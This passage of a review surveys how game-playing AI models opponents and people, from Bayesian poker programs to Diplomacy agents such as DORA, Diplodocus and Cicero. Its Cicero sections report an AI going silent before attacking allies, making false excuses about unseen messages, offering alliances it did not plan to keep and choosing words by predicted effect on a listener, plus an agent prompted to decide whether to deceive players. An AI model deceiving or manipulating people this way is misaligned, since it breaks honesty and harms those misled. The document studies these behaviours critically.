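P(strategy | hands seen) ∝ P(strategy) × Π P(hand | strategy)

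The product has one factor for each hand played so far. If a hand ended with the cards face up, its factor is the probability that the strategy would take the observed actions with those cards. If someone folded, the program adds up that probability over all the cards the opponent could have held.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be someone who never calls with a queen or someone who calls with it two times in three. The first player bluffs with a jack, and the opponent folds. The opponent holds a queen half the time and never folds a king, so an opponent who never calls with a queen would fold half the time, while one who calls two times in three would fold only one time in six. The odds that the opponent never calls with a queen therefore rise from even to three to one. The expected calling rate with a queen falls from 1/3 to 1/6, so bluffing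 with every jack is now worth 1/9 − 1/12, or 1/36 of a chip per hand. If the prior was sensible, the first player can now expect to win slightly in a game they previously expected to lose, after seeing one fold and without seeing the opponent's card.

In hold'em, the same situation almost never occurs twice, so a program has to generalise from one situation to another. An expert therefore described each possible opponent with ten numbers. Five covered the opponent's style, such as how often they bluff compared with the equilibrium rate. The other five described how the opponent thinks the program plays. These five gave the program a simple representation of another player's beliefs, which is a human model in the most demanding sense, though an expert wrote it by hand.

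Southey and colleagues tested the method in matches of 200 hands, a realistic number for play against a person. In Leduc hold'em, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting, the Bayesian programs won more than either an equilibrium strategy or a program that relied on frequencies alone. In full hold'em, the Bayesian method did about as well as the frequency-based program. The researchers drew these opponents from the same prior that the Bayesian programs used, which they acknowledge is the best possible case. They also assumed that opponents never change their strategy, which they call unrealistic.

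After some bad luck, the frequency-based program could wrongly predict that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then start folding, so the opponent never had to show the cards that could correct the prediction.

The Bayesian program could also settle on a wrong belief, because it considered only 1,000 strategies sampled from its prior. It typically assigned nearly all the probability to one of them in fewer than 20 hands. Ganzfried (2025) proves in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that more data does not always fix this. In his example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but the program considers only three strategies, with probabilities in that order: (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). None is right, but the first fits the data best in the long run because the product of its three numbers is the largest.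 The probability the program assigns to it therefore approaches 1. Because an opponent using that strategy would play rock least often, the program's best response is to play scissors every time.

Ganzfried offers a method that converges on the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed and the relevant decisions come up often enough. He still says that opponent modelling has had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

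### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how much a player can lose in two-player hold'em by using the wrong model of its opponent. The researchers built models of seven poker programs, usually from 5 million hands each, and calculated a strategy to exploit each model. The strategy aimed at a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand. Against the other programs, the same strategy lost between 305 and 701. An approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93 from A60, but it beat all seven programs. Its average result was +56, compared with +3 for the best of the exploiting strategies.

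The amount of data matters as well. Libratus's 120,000 hands against professionals were a small fraction of what went into each of these models.

Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, treats the model as only partly reliable. In an altered version of the game, the opponent must follow the model in a fraction p of hands and may play in any way in the rest. The program computes an equilibrium strategy for this game, for example with counterfactual regret minimisation. When p = 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p = 1, it is a strategy that exploits the model as much as possible.

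In the Kuhn example, the opponent who is free to do anything will always call with a queen, because that lowers the exploiting strategy's earnings most. The overall calling rate is then 1 − p, and the exploiting strategy earns 1/9 − (1 − p)/2. This is better than −1/18 only if p is above 2/3. The first player should therefore bluff with every jack only when they expect the opponent to follow the habit in more than two-thirds of hands.

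Kuhn poker is so small that the best strategy switches all at once, but in hold'em it changes gradually. Johanson and colleagues found that in hold'em, giving up a little of the profit against the model greatly reduced the possible losses. They also proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the model than the one their method produces.

A stricter approach permits no expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. This approach has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance. In large games, programs only approximate an equilibrium, so they cannot give that guarantee even when they do not adapt to the opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect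 Information Games* (2024) therefore sets a weaker requirement, that adapting to an opponent should not make a program easier to exploit than it would otherwise be.

### A network that reads past hands

The programmers of Loki, Poki and the Bayesian programs designed the opponent models themselves, deciding what to record about an opponent and how to use it. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) leaves more of this to training. Its agent is trained by reinforcement learning, with chips as the only reward, and is not told what kind of opponent it is facing.

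The network receives its own cards, the betting in the current hand, and a record of all completed hands against the same opponent. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, turns each past hand into a short list of numbers, and a second transformer combines these lists into a summary of the whole session. The network uses this summary, together with the current cards and betting, to choose an action.

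During training, the agent played against its strongest past versions, a wider collection of older versions, and weak players that the researchers wrote by hand. The weak players are based on familiar poker types, such as the "maniac", who raises constantly, and the "nit", who plays only strong hands. In Kuhn poker, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often breaks even on average against the nit, while a player who knew the nit's strategy could win a quarter of a chip per hand.

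The researchers tested the trained agent with and without access to its record of past hands. Its opponents were the weak players from training and a separate set of players it had never faced. The results below are average winnings in chips per hand.

| Game and opponents | Record shown | Record hidden | Equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, players from training | +0.38 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
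| Kuhn, new players | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Leduc, players from training | +1.10 | +0.54 | +0.41 |
| Leduc, new players | +1.16 | +0.52 | +0.53 |

The agent uses the record, and what it learned carries over to new opponents. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. Hiding the record may exaggerate its value somewhat, because the agent had never played without one after the first hand of a session. The comparison with the equilibrium strategy avoids that problem, and there too the agent won at least twice as much in every row of the table.

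This adaptation was partly designed and partly emergent. The network had no training target for predicting or classifying its opponents, so what it learns about them from past hands is implicit. But the researchers gave it a component for reading those hands and chose training opponents against whom that information would be useful. The paper does not report what happens when an agent with the same memory trains only against its league. That experiment would show whether self-play alone can produce the adaptation or whether researchers have to supply the weak players. The Overcooked results suggest that varied partners help, at least when the agent can act on the differences between them.

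*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) examines when information about an opponent is useful, using a game in which two agents with limited vision race for food in a maze. The researchers gave one agent a model designed to predict where its rival was heading. On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, and with the version of training that worked best for both agents, the model improved the agent's result by 0.4 to 0.6 pieces per game against the rival used in training. The benefit was close to zero against a rival that tried to reach whatever food was nearest the agent. The researchers explain that this rival's goal depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows. The model also helped little on a map where food was plentiful.

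When training was less stable, the agent with the opponent model kept part of its advantage even after the researchers blanked out the model's predictions. The model had apparently helped the agent learn, whether or not the agent still used the predictions. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only three training runs per setting, but the results suggest that predicting an opponent is useful mainly when the opponent's aims are hidden and affect what the agent should do.

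### Language models that keep notes

Lin and Hou (2026) make a stronger claim in *Readable Minds* that language models playing poker develop models of their opponents through interaction alone, but only if they have a lasting memory. In each session, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, played up to 100 hands of hold'em. Each copy could keep a file of notes between hands in half of the sessions, and the copies received advice on poker strategy in half. Each of the four combinations ran five times, for 20 sessions in all.

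Another copy of the same model scored the notes from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant the notes contained nothing about particular opponents, 3 meant they contained a prediction such as "when he checks, he's likely weak", and 5 meant they described what an opponent believed about the note-taker. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rescored a sample, and its scores mostly matched. Copies with memory typically reached scores of 3 to 5, and copies without memory scored 0 in every session.

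This perfect separation is much less informative than it looks, because the scores came from the notes and the researchers did not let the copies without memory write any. Those copies could still see information about the game and may have formed expectations that nobody recorded. The claim that nobody prompted the behaviour is also doubtful, because even the instructions without strategy advice told the copies to track their opponents.

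Evidence from the play itself is mixed. Copies with memory followed a standard cautious strategy in 67 per cent of opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for copies without memory. But when Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents, only 55.4 per cent pointed in the right direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more from the rest of the table. The sessions cannot show whether the notes helped players win chips, because either all three players at a table had memory or none did.

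There may also have been little to discover about the opponents, since they were copies of one model and differed mainly through chance. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the model's training text probably included poker strategy. One note calls an opponent a "calling station", poker players' slang for someone who calls too often. The memory file may have supplied details about the current opponent, but the model probably learned the kinds of player and how to beat them from human writing.

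## Diplomacy without negotiation: self-play agents among human players

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that is hard to win without help from other players, so the guarantee that lets a two-player poker program ignore its opponents' habits does not apply. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a Diplomacy agent entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game among agents that played like people. A year later, the agent that came first in a tournament with human players had a model of human play that its engineers had deliberately built in.

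### The rules

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by controlling 18 centres. If the remaining players agree to a draw, they share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. For example, three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each. The scores add up to 100 per cent, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third.

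On each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support the move or defence of another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. An army can dislodge a lone army only if a second unit supports the attack. Each unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from.

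In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate before writing their orders, and a later agent called Cicero does too. The "no-press" variant bans messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### Two ways to take Munich

Suppose Germany has an army in Munich, and France and Austria have one each in the neighboring provinces of Burgundy and Tyrolia. France and Austria both want to force the German army out, but they can do so only if one moves there and the other supports that move.

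| | Austria moves to Munich | Austria supports France's move |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Munich | Both attacks fail | France takes Munich |
| France supports Austria's move | Austria takes Munich | Nothing happens |

Suppose success is worth 2 to the player who takes Munich and 1 to the helper, and failure is worth 0 to both. If France moves and Austria supports, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is an equilibrium. Austria moving with France's support is also an equilibrium.

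Agents that train together might settle on the rule that the western neighbour moves while the eastern one supports, and their attacks would then always succeed. If people follow the opposite rule, the agent's joint attacks with them would fail every time. Both armies would move when the agent plays France, and both would support when it plays Austria. More self-play would not correct this.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that the full game contains many such choices. An order and its support must match exactly, so each way of matching them can be a separate stable equilibrium.

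### DORA

The agent, DORA, began with random networks and learned without any human games. Its value network estimated each player's eventual score from a given position, and its proposal network suggested plausible sets of orders for every player. On each turn during training, DORA kept 50 of the proposed sets per player and approximated an equilibrium among them using the regret rule that poker programs use. It scored each outcome with the value network. Training then moved the value network's estimates towards the value of that equilibrium, and the proposal network's suggestions towards the orders it contained.

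An agent trained this way can miss good orders because its network never generates them. In one position from a game against a person, Austria had more than 4 million valid actions, and only two could dislodge a threatening French army. DORA therefore also tried variations on its best current orders. It picked a place on the map, changed the orders of nearby units, and kept the variation that did best against the current equilibrium if the improvement was large enough.

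Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Five of its best players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA, which scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90 per cent of their games, so DORA was far from a true equilibrium strategy, and its advantage over people did not come from the zero-sum guarantee.

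The researchers entered one copy of an agent against six copies of another in the seven-player game. DipNet is a network that imitates human players, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU is a version of DORA's method that starts from human play. The table gives the single agent's average score in per cent, with standard errors of at most 2.6 percentage points.

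| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 |

Against six DipNets, which are weak players, DORA scored above the 14.3 per cent average but less than half SearchBot's score against them. Against six SearchBots, it scored below average. But a lone SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs than a lone DORA did against six SearchBots, so DORA was not simply a weak player.

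The best evidence that conventions were the cause comes from a second DORA, which the researchers trained from a different random start. When one copy of each agent played against six copies of the other, the two scored 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. The training method was the same, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain both results. The two agents had apparently learned different ways to cooperate.

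### Starting from human play

One remedy is to start training from networks that already imitate people. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, both networks continued to learn from self-play. In the second, called HumanDNVI-NPU, a fixed network trained on human games proposed all the orders that the agent considered during training. A separate proposal network learned from the results, but the agent used it only after training. The table shows each agent's percentage score against six SearchBots over the course of training.

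| Training updates | Both networks learn | Human proposals kept during training |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | – | 36.3 |
| 100,000 | 20.5 | 34.3 |
| 300,000 | 18.6 | 28.4 |

Both agents did better than DORA, which scored 11.0 per cent after 600,000 updates. They trained without DORA's search for variations, but this does not explain their advantage, because the search raised scores in a separate test.

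Both agents also got worse against human-like opponents the longer they trained. An agent that starts from human play begins with human conventions, but nothing in ordinary self-play preserves them. Restricting the agent to human proposals helped considerably, though its scores still fell.

### Penalising departures from human play

Policies that imitate people tend to be weaker than the people they imitate, while self-play agents predict people badly. DORA's preferred order for a unit matched the human player's only 29.1 per cent of the time, and HumanDNVI-NPU's matched 37.8 per cent. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a remedy that applies throughout play.

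Their method, piKL, uses an anchor policy τ, which is a network fitted to human games. Each player's policy π then maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here u(π) is the expected reward, and the sum runs over the available moves a. The divergence D is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected reward of move a, the best policy is

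π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose one move is worth 1.0 and people choose it 10 per cent of the time, while another is worth 0.5 and people choose it 90 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 and 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 134, so the better move has a probability of 94.3 per cent. At λ = 1, the weights are about 0.27 and 1.48, and the better move's probability falls to 15.5 per cent. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.23.

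The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the program works in rounds. In each round, it uses the formula to calculate a policy for every player, draws a move from each policy, and updates its estimates of Q. A further term, which shrinks over the rounds, keeps the early policies from reacting too strongly to the first few estimates.

This procedure can solve the Munich problem. If Austria, under the anchor policy, moves 90 per cent of the time and otherwise supports France, then France expects 0.9 from supporting and only 0.2 from moving. France therefore does better by following the human convention, even without a penalty on its own orders.

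With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better than that search did.

Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to an imitation model can improve its predictions of people. A chess network trained to imitate players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2 per cent of such players' moves, and 54.3 per cent when combined with a search anchored to its predictions. The gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in a much slower format, although the second figure is less certain. A likely explanation is that people plan more when they have time, and search captures some of the planning that imitation alone misses.

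### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues combined this penalty with DORA's training method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They fitted the anchor policy to about 46,000 games from an online Diplomacy site, using only moves by players in the top half of the ratings. They started training the resulting agent, Diplodocus, from the human-trained networks and applied the penalty throughout self-play.

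The researchers also replaced the single λ with a probability distribution, because people differ in how closely they follow common habits. Each value of λ describes a different type of player. If another player in the two-move example is equally likely to have λ = 0.1 or λ = 1, Diplodocus should give the better move a probability of about 55 per cent. During play, it used a distribution in which each player's λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

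Diplodocus chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so it departed from human habits whenever another move was clearly better. A high λ is useful for predicting other players, because they follow human habits, but it would mostly make the agent copy human mistakes if applied to its own choices. Even with a low λ, Diplodocus followed a human convention when doing so was advantageous, because it predicted that the others would follow it. The researchers used higher values on the first turn so that the agent's openings would vary and look more human.

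Two versions of Diplodocus, named Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low after the λ values used in training, played in a tournament with 62 human participants. Each of the 200 games had one AI agent and six people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play as well as possible against the imitation policy, also took part, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and the starting country, and covers the 43 participants with at least five games.

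| Participant | Average score (standard error) | Elo | Place by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% (4) | 181 | 1 |
| Best-rated person | 25% (6) | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% (4) | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% (4) | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% (3) | −20 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. The margins of error are too wide to show that either was better than the best people, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level. DORA, trained by self-play alone, scored close to the 14.3 per cent average, a much weaker result than its superhuman performance in the two-player version of the game.

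Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", citing a game in which it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another noted that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak".

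To find out what kept Diplodocus close to human play, the researchers compared agents that were trained differently but used the same search settings during play. DORA moved away from human play as training continued, and so did DNVI, which started from human imitation but had no penalty. Both were worse than Diplodocus-High at predicting moves in about 630 held-out human games and at playing against six human-like agents. Diplodocus-High's score against those agents rose considerably while its predictions of human moves stayed accurate. Adding the penalty only during play, to networks trained purely by imitation, helped little.

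In a further test, agents played in a mixed population of other programs. Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent, compared with 20 for an agent restricted to human proposals during training, 18 for BRBot, 15 for DNVI and 13 for DORA. Five of the eight programs used the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus, which may have helped it.

### A model that engineers supplied

These results show that the self-play methods these researchers tried needed human data to do well in Diplomacy, though other methods might not. They do not show a model of people emerging from training, because Diplodocus has one by design. Its anchor policy was trained to reproduce human moves, and its search uses that policy to predict the other players.

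The model also describes typical players rather than individuals. One expert observed that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Unlike Poki, which kept separate records for each poker opponent, Diplodocus depended more on a model of how people usually play than on information about its current opponents.

DORA could predict people's orders to some extent without having seen any human games. It matched a person's order 29.1 per cent of the time, whereas a random guess among 26 legal orders would match about 4 per cent of the time. DORA and the human players have the same rules and the same goal, so some orders are sensible for both, but DORA never learned the conventions that people use to cooperate.

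### Hanabi and Overcooked

In cooperative games, an agent can sometimes work well with people without any human data if it trains with varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 separate self-play agents for the cooking game Overcooked. They saved each agent at the start, middle and end of training so that the collection included different conventions and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions.

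In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with an ordinary self-play agent or an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred it to both. Variation in its training partners' skill was crucial. When the researchers trained it only with fully trained partners, its average with a model that imitated human players fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

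This weakens, but does not overturn, the case for human data that Carroll and colleagues made with the same game. The clone used in training had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so a better clone might have made a better training partner. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large collection of partners. That is a serious concern for Diplomacy, which has far more ways to coordinate than a small kitchen does.

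Artificial partners may also lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient to make than tomato soup. The reward does not account for a preference for tomato soup, so self-play partners all make onion soup. An agent trained with them then spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

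Training with varied partners might lead an agent to form an implicit model of its current partner, but it could also produce a fixed style that suits most partners fairly well. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difference with a guessing game. One agent sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and its partner must guess the number. Each pair that trains together invents its own code, so an agent with a new partner must work it out over 16 rounds. As the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them increasingly used a fixed compromise. An agent with a component designed to infer its partner's intentions adapted better and also did better in Overcooked.

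In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints, so conventions about hints matter a lot. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), agents trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, scored higher with people than agents trained with ordinary self-play.

In the newest results, language models write a game-playing program and improve it by testing it against itself. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired programs from independent runs in six kitchens of a harder version of Overcooked. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points, depending on the kitchen, while ordinary self-play agents averaged −81 to 40. In Hanabi, the language models received a written description of conventions that human players use, and their programs then cooperated better than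 earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions. A hybrid method that used such a program to guide self-play scored highest with bots trained on human games.

These programs learned nothing from human play during testing, but the language models that wrote them had learned from human text. Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six kitchens, and it got none right, so it had probably not memorised solutions to them. It may still have learned from human text which of several workable arrangements people tend to choose, and DORA lacked that information.

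## Cicero and the modelling of negotiating partners

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate privately and can break any agreement. Cicero was the first program to reach human-level performance in the standard game. Its engineers deliberately built in several models of people, all based on records of human games. They also tried to make Cicero honest, but critics dispute whether they succeeded.

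### The parts of Cicero

The records came from webDiplomacy, a site for playing Diplomacy online, and cover 125,261 games. Of these, 40,408 include messages, almost 13 million in total. Cicero's language model began as a general model trained on internet text, which the engineers then trained to predict the next message a player would send, given the board, the earlier messages, the player's rating and an "intent". An intent is the set of moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended with that message. During play, Cicero itself supplies the intent, and the language model expresses it in words a human player might use.

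The human records contain no intents, so another network had to infer them from the conversations. Lies would have made this network less accurate, because a liar's orders don't match their messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022, supplement) therefore removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. In a test on 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred moves matched the message 97 per cent of the time.

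A planner chooses Cicero's moves. It starts from a network that imitates human players and predicts everyone's orders from the board and the messages. The planner then applies piKL, the method behind Diplodocus, with this network as the anchor policy, to shift each player's predicted orders towards moves that would benefit that player. It judges positions with a value network trained through self-play that penalised departures from human play. This self-play included no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation.

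The network that only imitated human players was easy to mislead. In one position, it gave a 94 per cent probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the network changed its prediction to Belgium, with 85 per cent probability. Brown and colleagues suggest that people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the network had learned to associate the message with the move. The planner avoids this mistake by also checking whether the move would be good for England.

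### One exchange, step by step

In an example from the paper, Cicero plays France and is fighting England, though both would do better to stop. Cicero asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggests that England turn against Russia while France turns against Italy. The table shows how Cicero's plans depend on England's reply.

| England's reply | Planner's assessment | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
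| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea (85% likely) | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it cannot trust France | England will attack (about 90% likely) | Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if France's armies also leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

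Cicero uses predictions about people at almost every step. When the reply arrives, the imitation network predicts what a human player would do after such a conversation, and the planner adjusts this prediction to account for England's interests. Cicero does not separately estimate whether a message is a lie, so it relies on this adjustment for protection against false promises.

The planner predicts the moves of each of the other six players separately. If Cicero and England have privately agreed to attack Germany, the planner takes into account that Germany doesn't know this when it predicts Germany's moves. So the engineers built in a simple representation of what other players know. Cicero then chooses the move that does best against all the predicted moves, with a slight preference for moves that fit its conversations.

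Before replying to England, Cicero chooses an intent, which contains a move for each of them. Its own move is the one it actually plans to make. For England, it picks the move that helps Cicero most from those that England is likely to make and that a person might discuss at that point. The language model then writes candidate messages, and a series of filters removes those that are nonsensical or contradict the plan.

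One filter predicts the listener's reaction. For each of eight candidate messages, the planner recalculates what England would do after reading it and how well Cicero's planned move would then work. If the results differ enough, Cicero discards the worst three. This is a small-scale case of what worried Kumar and Garrabrant, because the system uses a model of a person to choose words by their predicted effect on that person. The benefit seems modest, since when experts preferred one message to another, they chose the one that had passed the filter 62 per cent of the time.

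### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation on each turn. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Among all 83 participants it ranked tenth, but six of the nine above it had played only one game.

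The researchers waited until after the experiment to tell the players that they had faced an AI, because they expected people to treat a known program differently. No message during the games suggested that anyone suspected a machine, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that people make similar ones.

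The conversations improved Cicero's coordination with people. On average, it gave or received 2.6 supports per game that matched the move they were meant to support. It would have averaged 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before each turn's conversation. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

### Silences and excuses

Cicero's engineers designed it to have most of its knowledge of people. The supplement lists eleven kinds of network, all trained on human games or on self-play tied to human games. But the engineers had not asked for some of Cicero's behaviour. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, describes this behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026).

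When Cicero planned to attack an ally, the language model wrote candidate messages that were honest about the plan. The filter that predicts reactions rejected them because a warning would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. It also sometimes fell silent when an ally rejected its plan and proposed a worse one. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the message in time, and players often forgave it. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who say such things after a silence.

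Dharna and colleagues present this as a strategy that Cicero learned to exploit through reinforcement learning. The system's design suggests a simpler explanation. The language model learned by imitation, and self-play involved no messages, so training never rewarded the model for an excuse that worked. The silence came from combining honest intents with the filter, and the excuse was probably a copied human habit. Neither required a model of people beyond those the engineers had built. Zijlstra gives no figures for how often this happened.

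### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

Cicero's league results do not show how much of its success came from tactics and how much from negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, knowing that at least one player was a program. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. For every country, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country.

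To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each turn's conversation, and took Cicero's planned moves from its intents. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to people.

Part of this difference may reflect distrust of machines, because players became good at spotting Cicero. The researchers scored the players' guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect, counting both missed programs and people mistaken for programs as errors. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Cicero's ability to pass as human in the league therefore seems to have depended on players not looking for a program.

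Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect could be zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins through strategy more than communication. But its strategy also depends on a model of people, because its planner predicts moves with a network trained on human games. So Cicero may still have needed information about people, even though it gained little from messaging its own copies.

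### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained the language model to express the moves in an intent, then gave it intents containing Cicero's real plan for the turn, rather than rewarding honesty directly. They acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. In a test that included only 20 such messages, the filter meant to catch them found 65 per cent.

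Cicero's main critics are Peter Park and his co-authors. Their survey, *AI Deception* (2023), calls Cicero "an expert liar" and accuses it of planning fake alliances in advance to trick other players. According to the news site Missoula Current, Park's team found its examples in game data that Meta had released with the Cicero paper. An article on PeerJ quotes the team, which also alleged that Cicero broke deals and told outright falsehoods. The journal version of the survey (Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive people without having anything like a wish to.

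The two sides apply different standards. Meta's method made each message match Cicero's plan for the current turn when Cicero sent it. But Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a sincere promise might no longer match the plan a few minutes later. The method also gave little protection against false promises about later turns, because a network that imitated people supplied the intended moves for those turns. Cicero could therefore propose a lasting alliance without planning to keep it.

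It is harder to argue that Cicero planned deceptions that ran over several turns. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it considered its messages only in terms of moves on the current turn, and did not model how they would affect its relationships later in the game. A player could therefore be left undefended by a false friendship that Cicero had not planned.

Zijlstra's account supports the critics in part. The PeerJ article quotes Cicero's programmers promising that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but Zijlstra describes it falling silent before doing so. Cicero's excuse that it had not seen a message was also false, since it had already processed the message.

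The only counts come from Wongkamjan and colleagues, who used software to compare what players promised with what they did. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it cannot detect a false offer of alliance. Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than people did, but these figures do not show whether it misled people in other ways.

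### Agents built on general language models

Since 2024, several teams have built Diplomacy agents from general-purpose language models, which learn about people from ordinary text. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used no records of human Diplomacy games. It prompts a model such as GPT-4 to work out who its friends and enemies are, what each player wants, whether a player is lying, and whether to deceive that player. It also plays against copies of itself and stores what happened to consult in later games.

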